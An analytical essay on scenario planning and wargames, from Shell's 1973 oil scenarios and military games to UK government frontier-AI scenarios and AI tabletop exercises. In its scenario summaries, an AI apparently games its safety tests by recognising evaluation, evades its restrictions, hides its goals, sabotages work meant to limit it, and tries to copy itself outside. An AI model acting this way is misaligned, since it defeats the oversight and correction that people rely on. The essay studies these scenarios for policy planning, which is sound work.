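Suppose a port is considering a $300 million container terminal. Its planners don't know whether trade will grow or stagnate over the next 30 years. They also don't know whether the region's suppliers will stay in Asia or move nearby and send their goods by truck. A more cautious plan is to build one berth for $100 million and add the rest later for $250 million if business is good. The table shows invented profits and losses, after all costs, in millions of dollars.

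| Future | Full terminal now | One berth first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trade grows, suppliers in Asia | +400 | +300 |
| Trade grows, suppliers nearby | −50 | +20 |
| Trade stagnates, suppliers in Asia | +50 | +60 |
| Trade stagnates, suppliers nearby | −200 | −40 |

The cautious plan earns $100 million less in the first future, the only one in which the port adds the other berths. It does better in the other three, by an average of $80 million. Users of this method usually avoid probabilities, but the table shows that the choice depends on how likely the first future is. Assuming the other three are equally likely, the full terminal has higher expected earnings only if the first future has more than about a 44% chance.

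The exercise turns a vague worry about trade into a specific choice, but it is a poor way to find a problem nobody has thought of. If all the port's cranes run on one company's software, a hacker could close the port in any of the four futures, and the table would not help the planners notice this. Covering more uncertainties quickly becomes impractical, since three would require eight stories and ten would require 1,024.

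The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), a review of 52 works on scenarios, describes related problems. Some researchers argue that the axes tend to exclude surprises because these developments seem inconsistent. In 1999 a US commission that warned of a major terrorist attack found that 20 earlier scenario studies of national security all mostly extrapolated current concerns. In another comparison, only 11 of 22 scenario studies included a sudden break with the past, and none of those 11 relied on a computer model.

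Different sets of scenarios can also be very similar. *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention* (Balarezo and Nielsen, 2017) describes a comparison of 13 studies of Russia's future. Nearly all the scenarios were a best case, a worst case, more of the same, or some regional variation.

### Shell's account of the 1973 oil crisis

The most famous success of scenario planning was at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. In late 1973, oil-producing countries cut production and raised prices, which roughly quadrupled. Pierre Wack, who led Shell's scenario planners from 1971 to 1981, explains in *Scenarios* (1985) how the company had prepared.

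Wack had started with a grid like the port's. At Shell's French company, he combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and whether France would open up its oil market. The four resulting futures led only to obvious strategies that contradicted each other. A later set of four scenarios for the whole group was no more useful to top managers. Wack concluded that scenarios that only put numbers on obvious uncertainties don't help anyone make decisions.

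The planners made more progress when they asked what each oil-producing country would want. They expected Iran's reserves to start shrinking after about five years, which gave Iran good reason to raise prices instead of production. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but little reason to pump more, because it would soon earn more than it could usefully spend and oil would hold its value better in the ground than money would in the bank. No country had both the reserves to meet the expected demand and enough use for the money. The planners concluded that a supply crisis was almost inevitable, although they couldn't date it. They reached this conclusion with little help from the grid, by asking what each actor would do, as Kokotajlo did in his AI stories.

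In September 1972 the planners showed top managers six scenarios. Three had a supply crisis in 1975. The other three assumed that there would be enough oil, and the planners worked out what that would require. One required three "miracles": huge discoveries in every region at once, producers willing to pump as much as customers wanted, and no war or accident that interrupted supply. The AI Futures Project uses the same test in its scenario scrutiny when it asks optimists to write out the world in which they are right.

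According to Wack, no more than a third of Shell's important decision centers acted on the 1972 scenarios. In 1973 the planners therefore addressed particular managers' concerns. They told the managers who produced oil that they would lose most of their concessions, and told the managers who refined and sold it that their industry would grow slowly. They also wrote two "phantom" scenarios in which the crisis came 5 or 15 years late, to see how much Shell would regret preparing too early. AI scenario writers could also test the regret from preparing too early by writing versions with later dates, since the dates they expect often move by years.

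### What historians question

*A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (Jefferson, 2022) gives dates and prices from Shell's internal documents that make the story less impressive. Michael Jefferson became Shell's chief economist in January 1974.

- **January 1971:** A forecast has no oil price above $2.75 a barrel by 1975.
- **January 1973:** The highest price in any scenario is $6.15.
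- **May 1973:** A paper with a single scenario warns of a threat to industrialized countries.
- **October 1974:** A scenario book introduces "the Rapids", a name for the coming turbulence that Wack places in the 1973 scenarios.

Jefferson had privately guessed $10–$12, which he says was about right. Shell's planners had foreseen the direction of the change and the reasons for it, but their highest price was only a little over half the actual one. By Jefferson's dates, they also named the Rapids a year after the crisis began. In *Ghost in a Shell*, a history based on Shell's scenario archive, Andersson (2021) writes that they started work on the Rapids in 1971, so the idea may be older than the name.

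The problem was also already known. Andersson mentions a 1967 study in which BP foresaw that OPEC, the oil producers' organization, would limit supply. Turnbull's *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'* (2022) adds that other oil companies warned governments about shortages. Shell's planners made the problem more specific by working out which countries would hold back oil and why.

Historians also disagree about how much Shell did with the warning. In its own history, Shell (2013) claims that the 1973 scenarios gained it billions of dollars, because it sold refineries and other installations or decided not to replace them. Bretton Fosbrook, whose dissertation *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (2017) traces the method's history, doubts that the scenarios affected Shell's operations. Turnbull replies that Wack's papers show some influence on the company, and finds signs in government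 archives that the method also influenced the British government.

At least one decision that the scenarios influenced went badly. A 1971 scenario in which coal and nuclear power expanded helped persuade Shell to buy half of a nuclear reactor business in 1973. Jefferson writes that Shell later concluded it couldn't build the reactor profitably, and sold its share back in 1981.

The worst omission was climate change. Andersson found almost nothing in the scenario archive about the environmental effects of burning fossil fuels, and concludes that Shell's planners didn't use scenarios to discuss atmospheric carbon dioxide until the late 1980s. Yet they were looking as far ahead as 2000, and scientists had warned the US government about carbon dioxide in 1965. The planners thought hard about how governments and oil producers might affect the company, but much less about the effects of its products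 on the world. An AI company that writes its own scenarios could easily make the same mistake.

Harvard Business Review (2013) defends Shell's method by arguing that it was never really meant to predict the future. If so, the method's accuracy in 1973 matters less than whether scenarios improve people's thinking, which researchers can test.

### Experiments with students

The first two experiments had opposite results on confidence. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker reported that MBA students gave wider ranges for quantities such as a company's market share after using scenarios, which suggests they had become less sure of their forecasts. In 1996 Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek found that psychology undergraduates who used scenarios were more confident in their 50-year forecasts of things like world population and Chicago's murder rate than those who didn't.

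The two groups of students may have differed because Schoemaker's group knew more about their subjects. His experiment also had no control group. He thought scenarios worked by making people overestimate the chance of a detailed combination of events, which offset their usual overconfidence. Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, report that they failed to reproduce his result in a similar experiment. The evidence that scenarios reduce overconfidence is therefore weak. Even if they do, a wider range doesn't show that the student has thought of a new reason for doubt.

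*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) tested 252 graduate management students for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are described differently. For example, a manager may prefer a plan that saves 200 of 600 jobs to one that loses 400 of them. Students who used scenario planning showed less of this bias. Scenario planning also improved the quality of their decisions, as rated by the students themselves, more than traditional strategy tools did. The experiment had random assignment and a control group, which makes it stronger than Schoemaker's, but Derbyshire and colleagues doubt that students doing artificial tasks can represent executives. Less framing bias could help people choose between known options but wouldn't necessarily help them notice a missing one.

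### Experts and real investments

*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) came closer to real planning. Three US transport agencies invited executives, officials and other experts to one-day workshops on what to build over the next 30 years. The researchers randomly assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios. Groups discussed their scenario, and each member divided 100 points among the proposed investments and could veto up to three as wasteful. The groups then compared their results. The experts answered the same questionnaire before seeing any scenario, after working with their own, and after seeing them all.

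At a state transport department, 55.1% of 343 judgments changed between the first questionnaire and the last. At an ocean port, 69.5% of 285 changed, while average confidence hardly moved, from 81.1% to 81.4%. These figures overstate the effect, because a judgment counted as changed even if the expert only became slightly more or less sure. At the transport department, the share of recommendations in favor of an investment fell only from 80% to 73%. The port's questionnaire had seven levels of confidence instead of four, which may partly explain its higher figure. There was also no control group, so some experts might have changed their answers after a day of discussion without any scenarios.

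When experts at the port changed their judgment of an investment after considering a single scenario, they became more favorable 63% of the time if the investment suited that scenario and less favorable 69% of the time if it was wasteful in it. The researchers had assigned the scenarios at random, so the experts were apparently moving toward whichever future they were given. Someone who reads only one AI story could be swayed in the same way.

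At a federal agency, 27 experts chose how to invest in 13 types of infrastructure. For each type, the least flexible option was to commit to specific projects, and the most flexible was to set money aside.

| Option | Before scenarios | After all scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (least flexible) | 65.2% | 50.1% |
| 2 | 15.1% | 15.4% |
| 3 | 12.3% | 23.1% |
| 4 (most flexible) | 7.4% | 11.4% |

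The shift makes sense for the same reason the port in the earlier example might start with one berth. For an AI regulator, a flexible option might be a rule that requires more frequent reports when research speeds up. But the questionnaire indicated which options were more flexible, and this may have led some experts to favor them.

At the first two agencies, the hosts had chosen the investments before the workshops, and the questionnaire covered only those. If someone had raised an overlooked danger in the discussion and convinced everyone, the study's figures wouldn't have shown it. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that future studies record the reasons people give for their choices, which would reveal new arguments.

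### Do companies that use scenarios perform better?

In 2001 Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis compared companies in two British industries, water supply and IT consulting. Those that used scenario planning tended to have higher profits and returns on capital. But the study can't rule out that successful companies have more money and time for scenario planning. Balarezo and Nielsen add that the sample was small and that companies using scenarios did worse on some non-financial measures.

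The European Environment Agency found little compelling evidence for the large benefits often claimed for scenarios. It found no study that checked afterwards whether organizations that used scenarios had chosen strategies that held up better. The evidence on learning is also thin. Balarezo and Nielsen describe one study in which organizational learning seemed to improve, but it had only nine respondents.

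One reason for the lack of experiments is that a company can't easily give scenarios to a random half of its executives and keep the other half from hearing about them. Many researchers also think laboratory experiments are too simple to represent a real company. Derbyshire and colleagues argue that experiments can still test parts of scenario planning, and recommend repeating the same experiment in several companies. They are right that this would be better than continuing to rely on Shell's example.

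Testing whether scenarios help people notice problems wouldn't have to be expensive. Researchers could ask people to list the problems with a plan, give half of them scenarios and the other half an ordinary discussion, and then ask everyone for a second list. Judges who didn't know which group had written each list could count the serious new problems. The torpedo study tested premortems in a similar way, but none of the studies described here tested scenario planning like this.

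The European Environment Agency cites research suggesting that managers may reject a scenario that contains a threat they have no good way to handle. Planners who discover such a threat may therefore need to suggest at least a first step, such as finding out how much time is left.

### Scenarios generated by language models

Language models greatly reduce the work of writing scenarios. *Leveraging Generative AI for Expanding Strategic Thinking* (2025) proposes using them to make scenario planning faster, less expensive and clearer in its methods. In a pilot project at the Australian university QUT, staff spent 60–70% fewer hours on the work and produced eight scenarios instead of the usual four, according to QUT's *Outsmarting uncertainty*.

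QUT describes the additional scenarios as adding diversity and depth, but its published results don't include how many new problems people noticed. Eight scenarios can easily all miss the same problem, as the studies of Russia's future show. Language models might make this worse, because organizations that use the same model could get similar scenarios.

In *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, Persson, Amann and colleagues instead used a language model to involve people more in writing scenarios about recycling in the Swedish town of Borås. This could help if the participants know things that planners don't. A recycling worker might see why a plausible story about sorting waste wouldn't work, but the researchers would have to record such objections to learn whether the method finds them.

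## Government scenarios on frontier AI and what they added

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. Officials at the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers, wrote five scenarios for the summit about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. GO-Science published short versions a week before the summit in *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023), but didn't publish the full versions until April 2025, in *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025).

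More than 70 experts contributed to the scenarios, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and seven people from Google DeepMind, among them its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Officials from the Treasury, the intelligence agency GCHQ and the Food Standards Agency also took part. Some contributors worked on problems that later scenarios made well known. Shahar Avin co-wrote the study of the tabletop exercise Intelligence Rising, and Charlotte Stix went on to lead Apollo Research's 2025 report on internal deployment. Any gaps in the scenarios were therefore probably not due to a lack of expertise.

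### From 27 uncertainties to five futures

The officials started with 27 things they couldn't predict, such as whether chips would run short and whether AI would learn to improve itself. They grouped these into five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls it and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate.

Giving each of the five uncertainties two extreme outcomes produces 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The officials narrowed these down using morphological analysis, comparing every outcome with every other and discarding combinations that didn't fit together. Thirteen remained, and a vote among the experts helped to pick five that were varied and interesting. The scores run from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

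| Scenario | What happens by 2030 | Capability | Open access | Safety | Use | Cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Open-source developers build powerful agents, which scientists, criminals and terrorists all adopt | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Reliable but specialized AI replaces many workers, and the public turns against it | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
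| AI "Wild West" | Many moderately capable systems, some from authoritarian states, make fraud and espionage easy | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | A company launches what it calls AGI, and nobody can test it fully | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| AI Disappoints | Progress slows, and investors and the public lose interest | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

None of the five final scenarios combines high capability with controlled access, weak safety and little international cooperation, although the experts thought these went together most naturally. The combination was among the original 32, so the officials must have dropped it either when they discarded incoherent futures or when they chose the final five. *AI 2027* is set in almost exactly this world.

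### An AGI that passes its tests

In the scenario Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, a breakthrough in model design in 2025 calms fears that progress is about to stall. Companies that give their workers AI do better than companies that replace workers with it, and AI drives a major medical discovery, so the public wants more of it. Near 2030, a large technology company launches a service that it calls AGI. The system passes every agreed safety check, and it can work on one task for weeks, set its own intermediate goals and control robots.

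The evaluators then begin to doubt the checks, because they can't tell whether the system behaves well in general or only because it recognizes the tests. Some researchers fear that it could get around its restrictions and start its own training runs. By this time businesses and households depend on the system, so pausing it for an investigation is hard.

GO-Science concludes that developers should design ways to recall a model well before anyone needs them, and that evaluators need either a method that doesn't rely on trying every possible use or tests that continue long after release.

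The safety score of 4 is odd for a story in which nobody knows whether the AI is safe. A department that looked only at the scores might consider this scenario reassuring. The story also ends as soon as the doubts appear, leaving open whether a catastrophe or a golden age comes next. So the officials never had to work out who would order a shutdown, whether the company would obey, or how the AI would respond.

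### What was already in print

Most of the risks in the five scenarios were well known by October 2023, and GO-Science expected future dangers to include larger versions of existing ones. The 2021 survey by Weidinger and colleagues had covered fraud, disinformation and cyberattacks, and worries about automation were much older.

The idea of an AGI that recognizes when it is being tested also had a recent source. In May 2023 a paper led by Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind listed the ability to tell testing from real use among the dangerous capabilities that developers should look for. Avin and Lewis Ho, another GO-Science contributor, were two of its authors. The scenario made the problem more specific by having doubts about the system arise only after a country has come to rely on it. In that case, a recall plan has to exist before there is any reason to use it.

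Unpredictable Advanced AI also usefully spells out how a known worry about open models could come about. A war disrupts the supply of chips, so open-source developers, who can't afford the few that remain, learn to combine small systems that need less computing power. Well-known researchers leave the big companies to join them because they think those companies have too much power. Together they build a powerful agent that the big companies take a few weeks to match, and hostile groups are ready to use it on the first day. A law that covered only large companies or very large training runs would not cover this agent. The scenario also shows how trying to prevent concentrated power can increase the risk of misuse.

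AI Disappoints, the least dramatic scenario, contains the idea most likely to have been discovered through scenario writing. After several years of failures and bad publicity, some companies stop telling customers that their products contain AI, and regulators then have trouble finding the systems they are supposed to supervise. This differs from the old joke that AI loses the name once it works, because here companies have a commercial reason to hide it. Without an account from someone who was in the workshops, nobody can tell whether the idea arose during the writing or an expert already had it.

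### The three later concerns, in 2023 and 2026

GO-Science published a new set of scenarios in June 2026, written with the government's AI Security Institute and its science and technology department. The new set added labor displacement as a sixth uncertainty and gave much more space to the three later concerns.

| Concern | 2023 scenarios | 2026 scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI research automated in secret | AI might improve itself, but no company first uses it privately for research | Automated research drives the fastest scenario, and the public gets models about six months late |
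| Seizure of power by a small group | Companies hold great power, but nobody uses it to take over | A partnership between the US government and AI companies controls the best AI, but nobody stages a coup |
| Gradual disempowerment | A short entry on "overreliance", and scattered hints | People approve AI decisions they barely understand, and taxes on wages shrink |

In the 2023 "knife edge" scenario, the company sells its AGI as a service from the start, so there is no period of internal deployment like the one *AI 2027* depends on. A runaway loop of self-improvement appears only among ten "wildcards", radical outcomes that the officials considered possible but unlikely by 2030. In another wildcard, governments rely so heavily on technology companies that the companies can influence world events at least as effectively as states.

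The summit paper's list of routes to catastrophe includes a company that gains a technical edge until its AI controls several vital systems. The disaster comes from those systems failing, and the company's managers don't try to rule anyone. The list also describes people handing control to AI until they can't take it back. The full version of AI Disrupts the Workforce, dated January 2024, mentions that strikes have little effect in heavily automated industries, which is part of the argument Kulveit and colleagues made a year later. The officials didn't consider what else workers lose when strikes lose their effect.

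Paul Christiano's 2019 essay described a slow loss of human influence. He sat on the expert panel that reviewed the summit's main discussion paper, which the UK government (2023) published on October 25. The scenarios neglected this kind of gradual disempowerment, even though the government was consulting Christiano and the scenario writers could have asked him about it.

The 2026 scenario Take-Off combines high capability, restricted access, weak safety and an arms race, a combination missing in 2023. American companies merge into a partnership with their government, which gets the best AI first. Allied intelligence services get limited access several months later, and the public waits several months more. The AI hides its goals and sabotages work that might limit it, and a leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server.

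The resemblance to *AI 2027*, published 14 months earlier, is strong. It doesn't prove that the officials borrowed from the story, because AI research and the evidence about AI's risks had also developed. But between the two sets of scenarios, self-improving AI went from a wildcard to one of five main futures.

Transformation Economy, a scenario in which AI is mostly safe, covers gradual disempowerment most fully. Managers overrule AI less and less often, unemployment rises to recession levels, and the government collects less tax on wages while paying more in benefits. The Government Office for Science warns that this could end the bargain in which people contribute work in exchange for resources. None of the scenarios includes an AI-enabled coup, although Forethought's report on the subject had been out for over a year. In Take-Off, the American partnership directs millions of AI workers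 and decides the most important military purchases, but no faction uses them against its opponents at home.

The 2026 update also dropped the combination of the most capable AI with open access, which one 2023 scenario had covered. The only 2026 scenario with very open access has the lowest capability score. Five scenarios can't cover every combination, so it is worth checking what a new edition has dropped as well as what it has added.

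### Canada, the OECD and a think tank

In spring 2025 the Canadian government's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, held a scenario exercise with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* urges governments to act immediately on the most challenging scenarios, because these are becoming more plausible and could arrive soon. British officials, by contrast, have avoided saying how likely any of their scenarios is. Working with a think tank may let officials help reach an alarming conclusion without having to endorse it officially. CIGI calls its findings preliminary, which is fair because the exercise lasted only one day.

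The OECD sorts its scenarios for 2030 by whether AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The British scenarios of 2026 use nearly the same division. Two people from the OECD's foresight work had contributed to the 2023 British paper, so this agreement is weaker evidence than if the two organizations had worked separately.

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank that isn't part of any government, used similar methods. It combined morphological analysis with expert groups inspired by the Delphi method, in which experts give judgments in rounds and can revise them after seeing the others' answers. It describes the result as a mixture of structured tools, judgment and practical limits, and doesn't claim that others could repeat it exactly. The British scenarios leave out their own government's decisions, but the method doesn't require this, since the Centre's scenarios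 are meant to highlight critical decision points.

### Who used the scenarios

The main evidence that the 2023 scenarios have been used is GO-Science's own statement that departments have tested policies with them. The best-documented user is the Department of Health and Social Care, but it used three scenarios that exist only in the 2026 set: Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off.

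The department assumed that AI would become highly capable and asked what this would mean for hospitals and care homes. It interviewed clinicians, regulators, AI companies and others, and used their answers to revise the scenarios. Through this work, the scenarios' users arrived at more specific questions, such as whether Britain should build its own medical AI or buy it, and whether the health service might become unable to leave a supplier.

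However, the department chose only futures with advanced AI, which left out both scenarios in which progress slows. It therefore couldn't test what would happen if hospitals trained fewer radiologists because they expected AI that then arrived late. Its published account describes how it adapted the scenarios but doesn't name a policy or budget that changed.

GO-Science also tested the 2023 scenarios with 32 members of the public, who met in three places and again online. They put safety ahead of capability and found risks easier to imagine than benefits. The scenarios probably encouraged this, since officials had deliberately left out any mostly favorable future. However, the participants had expressed more concern than excitement before reading them. Their main worries, including unemployment, crime and the loss of human skills, were already in the scenarios or in the news.

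### What officials find hard to write

The British scenarios leave out new British government policies so that departments can test their own. This makes sense for testing policies, but it makes the stories less believable. GO-Science admits that it is implausible for the government to do nothing until 2030, yet in one scenario ministers take no new action on AI even as terrorists use it to develop biological weapons. The rule also prevents the scenarios from showing harm caused by the government itself, such as a minister using AI to stay in power.

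Governments also have diplomatic reasons to be vague. The background chapter of the 2023 report states that Taiwan makes 92% of the most advanced chips, but in the scenarios a global conflict disrupts supplies from "a key manufacturer". The 2026 scenarios name the United States and China but refer to "strategically important regions" where readers would expect Taiwan. Most officials can guess what is meant, but a blockade, an invasion and an earthquake would call for different preparations.

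The government's choice of emphasis for the summit may have had a similar effect. The UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* lists misuse by non-state actors, for example in cyberattacks, as a focus. The invited governments could agree on that subject, but misuse by governments themselves would have been harder to discuss.

Officials can still be blunt. Although several AI companies contributed to the summit paper, it points out that many of the experts who say AGI is close have a commercial interest in the technology. Governments probably find it easier to question an industry's motives than to imagine misconduct by themselves or their allies.

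Rapid AI progress can also make scenarios outdated. AI Disappoints projected that AI would struggle with complex reasoning in 2030, but in the slowest scenario in the 2026 report, AI writes nearly all code and beats experts at software engineering. Some figures in the newer report are already older than others. An annex says that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every seven months. The introduction gives lengths of 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026, which is about seven and a half doublings in 23 months, or one every three months. A department planning for 2030 would reach very different conclusions from the two rates.

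The need for agreement is the most serious obstacle to finding neglected risks. In 2023, a scenario counted as plausible if the experts generally felt it could happen, and it then had to do well in a vote. Thirteen government bodies took part in the workshops for the 2026 set. This process removes mistakes and makes the result easier for departments to accept. But a risk that only two of 70 experts have thought about will usually lose, even if their reasons are good. GO-Science could reserve one of its five scenarios for a future that most experts reject but a few can defend in detail.

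## Role-play, wargames and emergency exercises: what they revealed and missed

In a wargame, a player can act on an idea that a committee would have voted down. The other players have to respond before the umpire rules on the result.

Suppose a team playing a government plans to stop a dangerous AI project by closing its data center. An author writing alone might have the company obey, but a player acting as its chief executive and trying to win might sue, move the model abroad, or offer the army a copy in return for protection. If the government team hadn't thought of the offer to the army, it has learned about a weakness in its plan.

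### Schelling's impossibility theorem

The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped develop Cold War crisis games, gave the best-known argument for this method in a 1987 essay (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Thomas Schelling: a person cannot draw up a list of things*, 2020). He wrote that people can't list the things that would never occur to them, however rigorous or imaginative they are. He concluded that games can produce insights that analysis, reflection and discussion can't.

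The theorem is true, but the conclusion is too strong. A colleague who reads a draft can also think of things its writer never would. A game adds an opponent with a reason to wreck the plan, and it makes the planners deal with the consequences for the rest of the day. Schelling also pointed out that roles give people cover. An official playing a foreign leader can mock the official's own government, and players can try out a policy without being responsible for proposing it. That could help governments, which find it hard to write scenarios about their own misconduct.

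Players still can't suggest an idea that none of them has, and designers limit the possible moves. In the 1950s two groups at RAND built rival versions of a Cold War game, each based on its own assumptions about the world. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), one group failed because it couldn't turn human behavior into useful and accurate numbers for game theory. The other group, RAND's social scientists, developed a game that universities and the State Department copied.

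These games surprised some of the people involved. In an interview with the broadcaster WGBH, one participant recalls expecting that it would be easy to design a crisis that escalated to the brink of nuclear war. The participant's first game was meant to study the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's nuclear bombers, because the organizers believed the important decisions would soon move there. After many games, hardly anything had happened at that headquarters. Leaders may be more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than planners assumed, or people sitting around a table may be calmer than leaders who are exhausted and under attack. More games of the same kind can't settle which explanation is right.

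### Nimitz and the Pacific war

Between the world wars, students at the US Naval War College simulated war with Japan more than 100 times, using model ships on a marked floor while umpires worked out the damage. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in World War II, later told the college that "nothing that happened during the war was a surprise" except the kamikazes, the Japanese pilots who deliberately crashed into ships.

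Historians give the games considerable credit. The navy first planned to send the fleet straight across the Pacific to relieve the Philippines. In the games, the fleet tended to arrive damaged and far from any dry dock, while the Japanese could repair their ships at home. The naval historian Norman Friedman argues that this experience helped persuade the navy to advance more slowly and capture islands for bases on the way, which is roughly what it did from 1943. He also thinks the games taught officers how much aircraft carriers would matter. Everyone already knew that the Pacific was wide, so the games contributed specification, which was very valuable.

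Nimitz's claim is still too strong. The Newport games didn't include the atomic bomb. They also left out a Japanese torpedo with a range of more than 20 kilometers, because the US Navy didn't know it existed. Japanese ships did great damage with it in night battles around Guadalcanal in 1942. American submarines in the games mostly scouted for the fleet or attacked warships, but in the war they sank more than half of the merchant shipping that Japan lost.

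Nimitz was also a former student of the college and was praising it years after the event. With so many games on record, at least one will resemble almost anything that happens later, but that helps only if officers can tell beforehand which game to take seriously. In an exercise at sea in February 1932, aircraft from two American carriers surprised the defenders of Pearl Harbor early on a Sunday morning. Japanese aircraft did the same in December 1941, because the navy had imagined such an attack but failed to prepare for it.

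The kamikazes illustrate Schelling's problem. Americans played both sides in Newport, and apparently none of them thought of ordering pilots to kill themselves. But Japanese players might not have helped much, because the tactic was a response to Japan's desperate position in 1944, which few officers would have imagined in 1935.

### Midway, and ships that came back to life

The people running a wargame can overrule a surprising result. In May 1942, Japanese officers rehearsed their attack on the American island base at Midway. The umpire rolled dice and ruled that bombers from the island had hit the Japanese carriers nine times and sunk two of them. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki reduced the hits to three and the losses to one, and even that carrier returned later in the game. A month later, the Japanese lost all four carriers they sent to Midway.

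Ugaki's correction was defensible, even though it looks like self-deception. In the real battle, bombers based on the island didn't hit any carriers, and dive-bombers from American carriers sank all four Japanese carriers. The planners' more serious mistake was to accept the ruling without asking what they would do if they lost two carriers for any reason.

Millennium Challenge 2002 is the best-known modern case. The US military spent about $250 million on the exercise, which combined computer simulation with live troops and had more than 13,000 participants. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy, a country in the Persian Gulf region. He expected the Americans to listen to his radio traffic, so he sent orders by motorcycle. When they gave him an ultimatum, he attacked first with massed cruise missiles and small boats. In the simulation, he sank 16 ships, including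 an aircraft carrier.

The organizers refloated the ships and carried on. They had a reasonable excuse, because thousands of real troops were waiting to practice a landing. Their defenders add that the simulation put the fleet unrealistically close to the coast and modeled its defenses poorly. The later restrictions are harder to defend. The organizers told Van Riper to leave some of his air-defense equipment exposed and didn't let him shoot down aircraft bringing in troops. He gave up his command in protest. The military later admitted in its own report that the organizers had restricted the enemy until "the end state was scripted".

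The danger from small boats was already known, since one had nearly sunk the destroyer USS Cole in 2000. Van Riper added a sequence of events in which an American ultimatum gives a weaker enemy a reason to strike first, while the fleet is still close together. The organizers could have let the troops practice their landing and investigated the result of his attack separately. By restarting with tighter rules, they also taught future players that a move could be ruled out for succeeding too well.

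### Three pandemic exercises before Covid-19

The British and American governments both rehearsed pandemics in the four years before Covid-19.

| Exercise | Imagined disease | Main problems it identified | What it left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice (UK, February 2016) | MERS, a coronavirus | Protective equipment, tracing contacts, choosing between quarantine and self-isolation | An outbreak too large for contact tracing |
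| Cygnus (UK, October 2016) | Influenza | Too little capacity in hospitals and social care, and no joint plan across government | Stopping the spread early |
| Crimson Contagion (US, January–August 2019) | Influenza from China | Confusion about who was in charge, too little money, and reliance on imported medical supplies | Developing a test for a new virus |

Most of the problems in the third column returned in 2020, even though people had already found them. Alice had even used a coronavirus. Its participants asked for a plan comparing quarantine with self-isolation for different kinds of contacts, and for a system to collect data on those contacts. Britain had neither ready when Covid-19 arrived.

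Cygnus involved more than 900 people and led to 22 recommendations. The official report concluded that Britain's plans and resources weren't sufficient for a severe pandemic. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, officials had completed only eight of the recommendations by June 2020. Some of the work had stopped because the same staff had to prepare for a no-deal Brexit. But officials did draft emergency legislation after the exercise, which the government used as a basis for the Coronavirus Act in March 2020. Drafting a law costs little and has a clear end point, while extra care home staff cost money every year and bring a minister no credit until there is a disaster.

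The Americans had even less time, because the draft report on Crimson Contagion came out in October 2019, only a few months before the first American cases of Covid-19. In the exercise, the imaginary virus infected 110 million Americans and killed 586,000. State officials didn't know which federal agency to ask for equipment, and manufacturers couldn't quickly make more masks and ventilators because they depended on foreign suppliers. The White House later pointed to a September 2019 executive order on better flu vaccines as evidence that it had acted, but the order addressed only the part of the problem that was specific to flu.

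The omissions, by contrast, came from the scenarios' starting assumptions. Cygnus began in the seventh week of the imaginary pandemic, when the disease had already spread across the country. Participants could discuss where to put the dead, but it was too late to consider whether Britain should have tried to stop the virus. The Covid-19 Inquiry found that British planners had prepared for the wrong kind of pandemic and hadn't properly considered a compulsory national lockdown. In the US, Crimson Contagion also used a disease that laboratories already knew how to test for. In early 2020 the first American test kits were faulty, and the government lost weeks in which it could have been tracing cases.

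These two failures need different remedies. An exercise that started earlier, or with an unfamiliar disease, might have led participants to think about lockdowns and faulty tests. But a fourth exercise that again found the shortage of protective equipment would have been nearly useless. Fixing the shortage required someone with a budget, a deadline, and an obligation to tell parliament what remained undone.

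### How the AI exercises work

Three groups have run most of the well-documented AI exercises, and their formats differ in who opposes the players.

| Exercise | Length | Players | Number of runs | Opposition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence Rising | 4–5 hours | Usually 4–12 | 43 in the main published account | Rival companies and governments |
| AI Futures Project | About 6 hours | About 12 | About 25 before *AI 2027* came out | Other players, one of them playing the AI |
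| RAND's "Day After" | 2 hours | 10–16 | Hundreds | None, since RAND writes the second crisis in advance |

In Schelling's terms, only the first two are fully games. In RAND's exercise, no one tries to defeat the players' plan, and the crisis gets worse in much the same way whatever they recommend. Players can still discover what they don't know, but not how a clever opponent would respond.

### Intelligence Rising

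A group of academics started developing the game Intelligence Rising in 2019. Four teams typically play the United States, China and two AI companies. Players use cards and dice, and the game continues until one side develops AI that transforms the world or something stops it. CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a page from a Cambridge University center that studies existential risk, lists doctoral students and leading AI laboratories among the game's users. The organizers survey players before and after the game, which can show that players changed their minds but not that their new opinions are right.

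The published lessons come from facilitators of the 43 games, which totaled about 200 hours of play. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), a race usually develops between the companies, which stress safety to governments but often give it a low priority internally. Governments that think they are losing sometimes attack to stop the leader from deploying its AI, and the developers say this has become a greater concern over the years. Players often reach international agreements, but these tend to be fragile. Misinformation and bias cause trouble long before anyone builds very powerful AI.

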